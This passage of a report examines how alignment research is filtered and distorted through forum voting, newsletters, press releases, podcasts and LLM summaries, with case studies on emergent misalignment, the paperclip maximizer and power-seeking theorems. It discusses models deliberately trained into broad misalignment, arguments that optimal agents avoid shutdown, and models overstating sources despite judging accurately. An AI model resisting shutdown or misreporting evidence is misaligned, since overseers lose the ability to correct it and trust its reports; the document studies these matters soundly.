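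A commenter on the 2019 retrospective gave Shah two more reasons not to worry: the newsletter clearly marked his opinions as opinions, and people in the field knew about cascades and would be on their guard. Shah agreed that the labels helped but was not confident that they were enough, especially for researchers reading outside their own area. The second reason is weaker. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade, who had good reason to think for themselves, copied other people's mistakes even when their own information contradicted them. The commenter also had a better suggestion, that two contributors could write separate opinions on the same paper.

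Shah's first reason became less convincing after 2019. It depended on the newsletter having too much varied material for one idea to dominate. Two years later there were fewer items, and he was choosing them partly because they fitted one framework. A big idea can be repeated this way without anyone setting out to promote it. The survival of the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm is better evidence for his view, although it shows only that he failed to change a belief people already held. He might have had more influence on questions about which they had no opinion yet.

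### How forum votes, moderators and annual reviews select

New posts on LessWrong rise with their karma, the total of readers' votes, and sink as they get older. No single editor decides which ones are prominent. The site asks users to upvote whatever they want to see more of, so a high score does not necessarily mean that readers checked a post or even believed it. Posts on the AI Alignment Forum automatically appear on LessWrong, where they are ranked the same way.

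An ordinary vote is worth one or two points, but a strong vote is worth between one and 16, depending on the voter's karma. According to a table by jimrandomh and other contributors, a strong vote from someone with 2,500 karma is worth seven points. Two people with that much karma could have given the AXRP episode on governance all 14 of its points.

Giving more weight to people with a good record makes sense if they are better judges, but under the cascade model, later voters may defer to a score that a few senior users have set. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior ones could not follow their elders. LessWrong has no such rule, so senior users can vote early. The survey also describes an experiment in which people could see which songs others had downloaded. The researchers ran several separate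 markets with the same songs, and the popularity rankings had little in common. If forum votes work in a similar way, luck in the first few hours may decide which of two equally good posts people read.

Moderators make a second kind of selection by choosing about three posts a week as "curated". These go out by email to subscribers, over half of whom typically open the message. The list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, about 12 times as many as the Alignment Newsletter had in 2021.

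Logged-in users now also get a third kind. Half the posts they see come from the usual ranking and half from a recommendation engine that uses their reading history, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. LessWrong bought the engine from another company, and the site's developers do not know exactly how it works. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* reports that in an early test, people who saw the recommendations clicked 20 to 30% more often than a control group. The developers still had doubts, and compared the project to standard warnings about AI systems that optimize for the wrong thing. They wanted to bring back good older posts, but the engine overwhelmingly recommended posts from the past year. Personal recommendations make it less likely that everyone will follow the same front page, but they also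 make omissions harder to notice, because no two readers have quite the same list.

Once a year, LessWrong users vote on which older posts were most valuable. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* says that one purpose is to help new or occasional readers keep up with important concepts. According to LessWrong, users first spend two weeks nominating posts. Any post with two votes goes into a month of discussion, and any that then receives a written review goes to a final vote. Voters have a limited number of points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. In the review of posts from 2024, each voter had 500 points. A vote of strength one used one point, and a vote of strength nine used 45.

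The selection is severe. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives these figures:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 196 |
| Chosen for display | 50 |

Only 363 people voted, and 135 of them cast six votes or more. The organizers weighted the votes by karma again, so a voter with 25,000 karma counted for five times as much as one with 10 karma. One writer, Joe Carlsmith, had six of the 50 winning posts. The top 50 posts from each year get a permanent place on the site. Kave (2024), in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*, sorted them into six "books", including AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety.

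The delay gives a fad time to pass, and reviewers can say whether they ever used an idea. A critical review with enough votes also appears alongside the post. But the review is much better at demoting overrated posts than at rescuing overlooked ones, because a good post that hardly anyone read in 2024 probably won't have two people who remember it a year later. The rules also discourage criticism of minor posts, because any review, even a hostile one, can move a post into the final vote.

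The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar voting system, but by default it ranks posts about the movement itself lower to correct for the many votes they attract. In a discussion of *Forum karma overrates some posts*, one commenter objected that building the community is a real-world problem too, but liked the idea of a section where staff would pick out valuable posts.

### Do safety and ethics researchers read the same things?

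A curator's blind spots matter less if readers also follow people with different ones. For safety researchers, the obvious people to follow are AI ethics researchers, who deal more with present harms such as biased hiring software. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

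The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 about safety or ethics. It grouped authors by which keywords their papers matched, and linked people who had written a paper together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links were between people in the same group. If people chose co-authors at random from two groups of similar size, the figure would be about 50%.

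That number needs some care because 51% of those authors had papers that matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were within their own group. Those percentages combine to give exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to one of the two groups. The calculation therefore seems either to exclude the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side. If it excludes them, the result describes the less mixed half of the field.

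Roytburg and Miller's other measures show a smaller divide. Five or fewer steps through co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, and would have connected 21.5% if the labels were random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was only 15.0%, so they were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two groups, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most research networks have a few very well-connected people, and this one would depend on them even without a split between safety and ethics.

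The study is weakest on the people and writing most relevant to this report. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, which make up much of what alignment newsletters cover. It also excludes authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of all authors and probably included most newcomers.

Co-authorship is also a poor guide to what researchers read. Subscribing to a newsletter takes far less time than writing a paper together, and people may subscribe precisely because they don't work with anyone in that field. Shah had met a few researchers interested in ethics, fairness and bias who said they were interested in the Alignment Newsletter, so there was at least some overlap. Nobody has measured how much, but the editors of a safety newsletter and an ethics newsletter could find out by counting the email addresses that appear on both lists.

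## How a summary changes what a study says

Shortening a paper means leaving out some of the conditions on its findings. Most research on these omissions comes from medicine, where people have compared papers with press releases, news stories and, more recently, summaries by language models. Medical findings usually involve a treatment, a group of patients and an outcome, so it is fairly easy to see when a summary goes beyond the finding. Alignment papers are more varied, and hardly any studies have counted how often their summaries do this.

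### How a claim grows

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. The abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The summary changes the past tense to the present, so a result about one group of women reads like a general fact. It also turns an association into a cause. Women with healthier habits may differ in other ways, such as income, so the association alone can't show that changing a habit would lower anyone's risk.

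Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, rated causal claims by strength. From weakest to strongest, a writer can say that wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, might increase the risk, can increase the risk, or increases the risk. Each step sounds small, but a finding may be rewritten several times before it reaches a reader, and the changes can add up.

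Summaries also drop numbers and conditions. In another of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, a trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks at two particular doses. The model LLaMA 3.3 summarized this result as "an effective and safe treatment option". Peters and Chin-Yee call this kind of sentence a generic, meaning a claim about a category that doesn't specify how much of the category it covers. "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret generics differently, so readers may take a generic to cover much more than the researcher who wrote it intended.

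A summary can also turn a description into advice. According to one abstract, the results supported using the Mediterranean diet, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". The equivalent in alignment would be changing "models trained this way misbehaved" to "companies should stop training models this way". Whether that advice is good also depends on the downsides of stopping and what companies would do instead, which the experiment didn't examine.

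Sumner and colleagues also looked for animal results that writers had presented as human ones. Summaries of alignment research can make a similar mistake with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them. If a summary leaves out the deliberate training, the behaviour sounds like something ordinary AI systems do.

### Press releases and the papers behind them

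Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated only if it went beyond the paper.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
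|---|---|---|---|
| Advice stronger than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The paper also gives these gaps as odds ratios of 6.5, 20 and 56, which are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they rise very quickly as the chance approaches 100%. For animal studies, exaggeration was about nine times as common in news stories that followed an exaggerated press release, so summarizing the result as "56 times as likely" would exaggerate it.

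These are correlations too. A press officer and a journalist might each overstate a paper's tempting result independently. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so Sumner and colleagues are probably right that a lot of the exaggeration passed from the releases to the news stories.

Scientists share the blame for exaggerated press releases, because universities usually draft the releases with the researchers and get their approval before sending them out. Sumner and colleagues conclude that most of the responsibility must lie with the scientific authors. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases were exaggerated.

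Sumner and colleagues found no significant evidence that exaggeration attracts coverage, which is the usual excuse for it. Exaggerated press releases did get into the news slightly more often, by about seven percentage points in each of the three categories, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Some of the distortion starts in the study's own abstract. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, looked for "spin", which they defined as reporting that emphasizes a treatment's benefits, whether intentionally or not. Of the 70 medical trials they checked, 28 (40%) had spin in the conclusions of their abstracts. The most common form was failing to acknowledge that the trial's main result was not statistically significant.

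Of the press releases, 93% had spin when the abstract did, compared with 17% when it did not. Yavchitz and colleagues found news stories about 41 of the trials. The abstract had spin in 17 of these, and in 16 of those 17 both the press release and the news story repeated it.

Spin also seemed to mislead readers. Pairs of assessors judged each treatment from either the full paper or the press release. They considered 54% of the treatments beneficial based on the papers, and 79% based on the press releases. They overestimated the benefit in 48% of cases when the press release had spin, and in 8% when it did not. Identifying spin takes judgement, though, and the two people who did it agreed only moderately.

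Busy newsletter writers often work from abstracts, so they can repeat an abstract accurately and still pass on a claim that the rest of the paper doesn't support. Sumner and colleagues would have missed such claims because they used the paper as their baseline.

Two 2026 studies suggest that relying on abstracts is still risky. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. In most fields other than the social sciences and humanities, papers tended to state their result more strongly in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion, where authors usually explain the limits. The ratings came from a single model and may reflect its weaknesses.

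*SciZoom* (2026) found that in machine learning, the field closest to alignment, hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8% less common in abstracts after language models came into wide use. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed. Hedges were already rare. For abstracts of 200 words, the figures work out to about one hedge for every 2.7 abstracts before and one for every 3.4 after. The drop is consistent with AI writing tools removing caution, but authors could have changed their habits for other reasons.

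### Summaries by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarize abstracts and full articles from leading science and medical journals, and collected 4,900 summaries. They classified each text's conclusions as "generalized" if they included a generic claim, a present-tense claim about results, or a recommendation.

The highest rates came from a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many more of the summaries had them. For example, when given a simple request, LLaMA 3.3 produced 89 summaries with generalized conclusions, 69 more than the original abstracts.

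| Model | Simple request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies might backfire, like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. They also tried only one wording, so a more specific request, such as "keep the sample size and the past tense", might have worked better.

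The abstract of their paper gives a range of 26 to 73% for the three worst models, in a sentence that begins "Even when explicitly prompted for accuracy". But the 26% was DeepSeek's result after a simple request. When the researchers asked for accuracy, the range was 60 to 73%, so the abstract understated the problem.

*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, from Utrecht University, where Peters works, says the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether conclusions were broader than the source, and a broader conclusion can still be true. They say they did not assess whether the original texts' generalizations were justified.

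The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, written by experts for other doctors. They describe the AI summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalizations, but this is another odds ratio. If 40% of the human summaries had contained broad generalizations, odds nearly five times as high would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries did, which is less than twice as many.

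The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. This is encouraging for newsletters such as Shah's, in which researchers wrote for other researchers. But the study covered only 100 articles, too few to rule out that the odds of a generalized conclusion were more than twice as high in the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that a university press office, which has more reason to promote its research, might do worse than Journal Watch.

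Their method would need some changes to work well on alignment papers, because machine learning researchers routinely report results in the present tense. The emergent misalignment abstract, for instance, states that "Training on the narrow task of writing insecure code induces broad misalignment." The method would class this sentence as already generalized, so it could not detect a summary that generalized further. A better test for alignment would check whether a summary keeps the model, the training data and how often the behavior occurred.

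### Do the newest models still do this?

All ten models are now out of date, and later tests have measured somewhat different things. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Raters who didn't know which was which scored each summary out of five. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT's and Claude's scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. A reader who judges a summary by how smoothly it reads may therefore choose the less faithful one.

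Human writers had a different weakness when they turned research papers into science news. They added background information that was true but not in the paper. Their summaries scored below the models' average when Liu and colleagues allowed only facts from the paper itself, but the scores recovered when the researchers also checked claims against outside sources. Newsletter writers add background too, which can be very useful, but readers may not be able to tell which claims come from the paper.

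*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports the best results for AI. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer, and there was no made-up or distorted information in 75 answers. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be around 4%. The study counted omissions separately, and larger models left out more than smaller ones. A claim usually becomes broader because somebody has left out a condition, so an answer can be free of distortions and still be too broad.

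The strongest recent models can also overstate what a paper covers. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models including GPT-6 Astra whether anyone had already studied research questions taken from 40 newly accepted papers, which the models could not see. In 43 cases, a model claimed that an earlier paper came close to answering the question. Separate checks of those earlier papers found that 34 of the claims were wrong, because the earlier work differed in several important ways.

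The models could usually spot these mistakes. When Zyskind had them check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. When it had to answer yes or no, Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge better but also to have a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

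None of these tests repeats Peters and Chin-Yee's count, so 26 to 73% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for today's models. Factual errors have probably become less common. But models still overstate their sources, at least when describing related research, even though they are often capable of describing it accurately.

### Emergent misalignment in a newsletter and on a podcast

When Owain Evans discussed the emergent misalignment paper with Filan on AXRP (2025), he gave many of the qualifications that a summary would need. His team had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then asked it open-ended questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Most answers were not badly misaligned, and the model might invite Gandhi and Martin Luther King, for example. About 20% of answers were badly misaligned on questions the team had selected because they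 tended to bring out bad behaviour, compared with 6% on a wider set that the team had preregistered, or fixed in advance.

Evans also described the controls. The original GPT-4o gave practically no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. A version trained on secure code gave misaligned answers perhaps 1 or 2% of the time, which might just be because training on code makes a model's other answers a bit more random. A jailbroken version, which the team had trained to go along with harmful requests, also gave very few.

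Two summaries for general readers show how much of this a summary can keep. They are Mowshowitz's newsletter post *On Emergent Misalignment*, from the week the paper came out, and the opening of Qureshi's description of a later 80,000 Hours podcast episode with Evans.

| Qualification | Evans on AXRP | Mowshowitz's newsletter | Opening of the 80,000 Hours description |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | 20% on selected questions, 6% on preregistered ones | Nowhere near 100%, and about 50% on one question | No rate |
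| Which models? | GPT-4o and some open models, with a higher rate in GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o and an open model, with some signal in GPT-3.5 | "AI models" |
| Compared with what? | Low but not always zero rates in the controls | "No misalignment" in the main controls | No controls |
| Why does it happen? | An intuition, but "we don't know" why the rates are what they are | His own theory, which he says could be very wrong | The team discovered a "dial" |

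Mowshowitz's newsletter begins with by far the strongest language. He writes that the models "more or less grow a mustache and become their evil twin", and quotes someone else saying they become "completely misaligned". But he also prints the whole abstract, which says that the models sometimes act aligned, and later reminds readers that the rates are well below 100%. The newsletter gives a reasonably accurate picture to someone who reads to the end, but not to someone who stops after the first few paragraphs.

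He also makes smaller slips. He reports that the controls showed no misalignment, but Evans described a little. He writes that the other bad behaviour appears "if and only if" the model is in a state where it would write malicious code, but a few paragraphs later he describes models that learned this behaviour from lists of "evil numbers" such as 666.

The podcast description goes further. Qureshi called it mystifying on the show that there is "like an 'evilness dial'", according to the transcript from 80,000 Hours. The description presents the host's comparison as something the researchers "discovered" inside AI models, a dial that sets how evil the models are. The quotation marks around "dial" hint that the word isn't literal, and the episode also covers later experiments, so the description is not only a summary of the 2025 paper. But a newcomer could easily think the team had found a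 particular component that anyone could turn up or down.

Very short summaries tend to omit the rate of an effect first. DAIR.AI's digest entry on Betley and colleagues mentions the narrow training but says only that the models "frequently" produced harmful content. This is hardly an exaggeration, since Evans told Filan that the bad answers could be "fairly frequent", but readers could take it to mean anything from 5% to 80%. FAR.AI's summary of a talk by Evans about Betley and colleagues' findings says that the training "causes" models to express harmful views. That word is fair because the team compared models that differed only in their training, but it would be much less fair in a summary of a survey.

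In February 2025, the OECD's incident monitor also carried an AI-written summary of Betley and colleagues' work. The summary mentions the insecure code, but the monitor lists the experiment as an incident or hazard. Someone scanning the list might not realize that researchers had produced the behaviour on purpose to study it.

Later research supports some of the broader claims. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers in 27 to 35% of responses from three models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material, so the effect isn't limited to code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the effect "broad (yet uneven)". A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argues that the usual scoring method overestimates the effect by counting answers that don't really fit the definition.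 An early summary that said "narrow training can make models broadly misaligned" has held up fairly well, but partly by luck, because most of this evidence didn't exist when it was written.

Lack of space is not a good excuse for leaving out the rates, since a summary can include them in about 40 words: "Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave badly misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 6% on preregistered ones. A version trained on secure code did so about 1 or 2% of the time."

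### What changes when people listen

Narration can make the mathematics in a paper unintelligible. A narrator might read the formula for the chance of a correct information cascade, p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²), as "p times p plus one, over two times one minus p plus p squared". A listener who pictured this without the brackets would calculate a 122% chance of success when p is 0.9, instead of the correct 94%. A careful narrator can say where the brackets go, but few people could then keep the whole formula in mind. Links are also harder to use in audio, because a listener who wants to check a claim has to stop and find the link in the show notes.

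In an interview, important figures can also come late, and people speak from memory. On AXRP, the discussion of emergent misalignment starts 72 minutes in, and the 6% and 20% figures come up about 15 minutes later. When Filan asked how much higher the rate was in GPT-4.1, Evans said it had gone up to something like 60% but that he had forgotten the exact number. Filan promised to link to the results in the description and the transcript, but this helps only people who look there.

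But Evans also told listeners things they could not have learned from the paper, such as the GPT-4.1 results, which had appeared only on Twitter. Filan's remark that the model's answers seemed oddly theatrical prompted an important caveat from Evans, who explained that the team had chosen some of the examples in the figures partly because they were amusing and over the top.

AI-generated podcasts imitate this format without the researcher. Tools such as Google's NotebookLM can turn a paper into a chat between two synthetic hosts, which may make a dry paper easier to follow. But the hosts' dialogue draws only on the paper and the model's training, so their questions can't bring out how the researchers picked their examples. The tool also adds comparisons and expressions of amazement that aren't in the paper. Listeners may struggle to separate these additions from the findings, especially when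 the conversation sounds like an interview with an expert.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether people who listen to alignment papers understand them as well as people who read them. A course could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning half of its students to read a paper and the other half to listen to the narration, then asking them a week later how often the model misbehaved and what the researchers compared it with.

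### What might keep summaries accurate

Authors who review a summary of their paper can correct misunderstandings, and they may notice gaps that readers can't, such as the claims Shah left out because he thought they were wrong. But scientists had approved most of the press releases that Sumner and colleagues studied, and at least a third in each category were exaggerated. Authors benefit when their work sounds more important, so their review is probably most useful for technical details.

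Shah and Clark both label their opinions, but no one appears to have tested whether readers remember which claims came from the newsletter writer and which from the paper. Labels also don't remove every bias. Of the 70 press releases that Yavchitz and colleagues examined, 58 quoted authors, editors or other experts, and about half of those played up the results. The quotation marks showed who was speaking, but the overall impression was still too positive.

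Writers can also say how confident they are in a finding. *CalBrief* (2026) tested this with language models by asking them to brief readers on 16 sets of AI papers. The models became systematically too cautious when given an explicit policy for matching each conclusion to the strength of the evidence. If every item in a digest comes with the same warning, readers can't tell the weak findings from the strong ones. A specific caveat, such as "in one model" or "on selected questions", is more informative.

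Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats made press releases less likely to get news coverage. Releases that included a caveat about a causal claim were covered 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one. Very few had caveats, so the difference could easily be chance, and press officers may have been more willing to include them when they already expected a lot of interest.

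Links to the original take almost no effort to add, but only about half of the press releases in Yavchitz and colleagues' study included a link or a full reference, and just 14% mentioned any limitations of the research they covered. The Alignment Newsletter's low click rate suggests that most readers won't check the original even when there is a link. A link lets a few careful readers find a mistake and tell everyone else, but any qualification that changes the meaning of a result needs to be in the summary itself.

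Peters and Chin-Yee recommend generating AI summaries at a low temperature. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. They also suggest that developers make models report results in the past tense.

Checking the claims separately may work better. Zyskind built new answers from each model's yes-or-no judgement and that model's own checks of the cited papers, and the share of Astra's answers that clearly described an open question as open rose from 8% to 95%. In another test, telling all six main models to state their judgement first raised the share only from 52% to 63%, because they still went on to overstate the earlier work. A newsletter writer could run similar separate checks by giving a model the full paper and asking whether it supports each sentence of the draft.

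Public criticism may also help. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases improved after researchers drew attention to the problem. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the criticism caused the improvement.

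## Alignment ideas whose meaning changed in retelling

People have argued publicly for years about what a few famous alignment ideas mean. The original texts, many of the retellings and the authors' complaints are still online, so we can compare them. This section covers four ideas: the paperclip maximizer, a set of theorems about power-seeking, a slogan about reward, and a measure of the length of tasks AI can do.

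### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips twice, first to argue that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly everything, need not share human motives. Its only goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used the example to describe an accident. A well-meaning team, which Bostrom did not describe as wanting any paperclips, makes a big mistake in designing the system's goals, and the system starts turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

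In the version of the paperclip story that spread, unlike the original, someone wants the paperclips. They tell a powerful AI to make as many as possible, and it does so at the expense of everything else. The computer scientist Venkat Arun tells this version in an undated blog post, *Let's make paperclips!*, and calls it a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI. Robert Miles tells a similar story about a stamp-collecting AI in a video.

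Yudkowsky complained about this version on Sam Harris's podcast, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He recalled someone arguing that humans shouldn't constrain things smarter than themselves, because whatever those things created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky had answered that a superintelligence might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning that chance would determine which outcomes it preferred. Its favorite outcome might be a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip. He had chosen paperclips as an example of something worthless even to a very open-minded observer.

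Yudkowsky said that as people retold the paperclip maximizer idea, it became a story about an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. He expected the first human-level AI to come from a research lab, whose staff would not be "dumb enough" to ask for paperclips. He worried instead that developers might be unable to give a system their chosen goal and make it keep that goal.

The two versions suggest different solutions. If the danger comes from a bad instruction, developers can write a better one, perhaps by asking for only a hundred paperclips, but careful wording may not help if training can leave a system with a goal that nobody chose. Someone who has heard only the factory story may also conclude there is no danger, because nobody would give a powerful AI such a silly order.

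Even in that interview, the conversation soon returned to AIs given instructions. Harris first restated the point well, as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but then described an AI that resists being turned off because its goal is to cure Alzheimer's. Yudkowsky agreed with most of this and added Stuart Russell's example of an AI told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. These examples explain why a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. They are also easier to picture than a goal that appears by accident, which is probably why people keep telling the story that way.

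It is not clear who thought of the paperclips first. The earliest public mention anyone seems to have found is a message Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list on 11 March 2003, almost five months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, though Bostrom would have written the paper some time before presenting it. Yudkowsky's message fits his later account in one respect, since he remarks that making endless paperclips seems stupid to us only because of our own morality, but it doesn't mention molecules or explain how the AI got its goal. In February 2023 he offered $200 for an earlier message that he remembered as containing the fuller idea, and there is no sign that anybody found it.

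Yudkowsky may well be remembering correctly, but the surviving texts from 2003 don't show that the factory story replaced a different original. Readers who thought the lesson was about programmers' mistakes could have taken that from Bostrom's paper. Bostrom's wording is ambiguous, because a mistake in designing a goal system could mean choosing the wrong goal or failing to install the right one.

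LessWrong's editors sided with Yudkowsky and renamed the paperclip maximizer. The entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". According to a historical note, many people had thought the example was about outer alignment, which means giving an AI the correct goal, when it was meant to be about inner alignment, which means getting the AI to adopt the goal its developers gave it. Researchers began using the term "inner alignment" only in 2019, so the note describes an idea from 2003 in later vocabulary.

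The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer* entry shows that the account of the idea's origin also changed. An early version cited Bostrom's 2003 paper as the first description. When Raymond Arnold renamed the concept, the new text traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Arnold then changed this to say that Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the mailing list. In the same edit, he attributed the inner alignment lesson to Yudkowsky's later statements instead of presenting it as established.

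All of this had happened by 5 April 2023, when the last edit shown on a copy of LessWrong's entry was made. The new name has not replaced the old one. The renamed entry still quotes Bostrom's line about paperclip factories, and LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a separate page last updated in October 2025, defines the concept simply as an agent that takes whatever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. A forum post called *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* mentions Yudkowsky's regret about the "common bastardized version", but warns that we don't know how to ask for ten paperclips without getting a massacre. The writer has kept the instruction to make paperclips and added Yudkowsky's point that wording it precisely won't save us.

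Later research has pursued both problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) examines when optimizing a proxy, a stand-in for what people want, could make a system behave worse. That problem is closer to the retelling, while work on inner alignment is closer to Yudkowsky's account. But researchers had many other reasons to study both, and there is no evidence that anyone chose a project because of the version they had heard.

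### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace stories like this one with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they first posted in 2019 and published at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. Rohin Shah co-wrote the paper and Daniel Filan gave feedback on it, so two of the field's best-known curators knew the work firsthand.

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states. In each state an agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and a value near 1 makes it very patient.

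Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average reward an agent could get from there if it might have any of a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction converts the total to a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent is stuck in one state forever, as it would be after a shutdown, its power is 1/2, the average value of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

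The argument about shutdown works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down or settle permanently in one of three other states. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, the best policy is to avoid shutdown. With 999 other states instead of three, the best policy avoids shutdown in 99.9% of the assignments.

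This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most". They don't need to assume that rewards are random, because the count gives the same result whatever set of rewards they start with. They apply the argument to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. For most ways of rewarding the game's possible states, a patient player should avoid ghosts, because staying alive leaves far more options open.

This doesn't imply that an AI trained with most reward functions will probably seek power, though someone could easily read it that way.

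"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" counts reward functions by shuffling rewards between states, but developers don't choose rewards that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. A typical reward function in their count looks nothing like one a person would write. They suggest that optimal robots would tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it rules out every future state with an intact vase. But a robot rewarded only for reaching a door has no reason to protect the vase.

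A second reason is that the theorems describe the best possible policy and leave out training. Training changes a real system's behaviour step by step and stops well short of the optimum. Turner and colleagues write that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

Even optimal policies don't always favor states with more power. An appendix describes a small world in which one action leads to a state with more power (3/4, compared with 2/3), but another action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Going to the higher-power state is a detour for an agent that already knows its destination.

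"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" warns against applying its results to trained systems, but it also encourages that reading. The abstract opens with speculation about "intelligent reinforcement learning (RL) agents", which learn from rewards, and has no caveat about trained systems. In the discussion, Turner and his coauthors write that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, and that they expect their key conclusions to generalize beyond optimal policies. A newsletter writer who reported only the abstract and those remarks could give readers the broader claim without making anything up.

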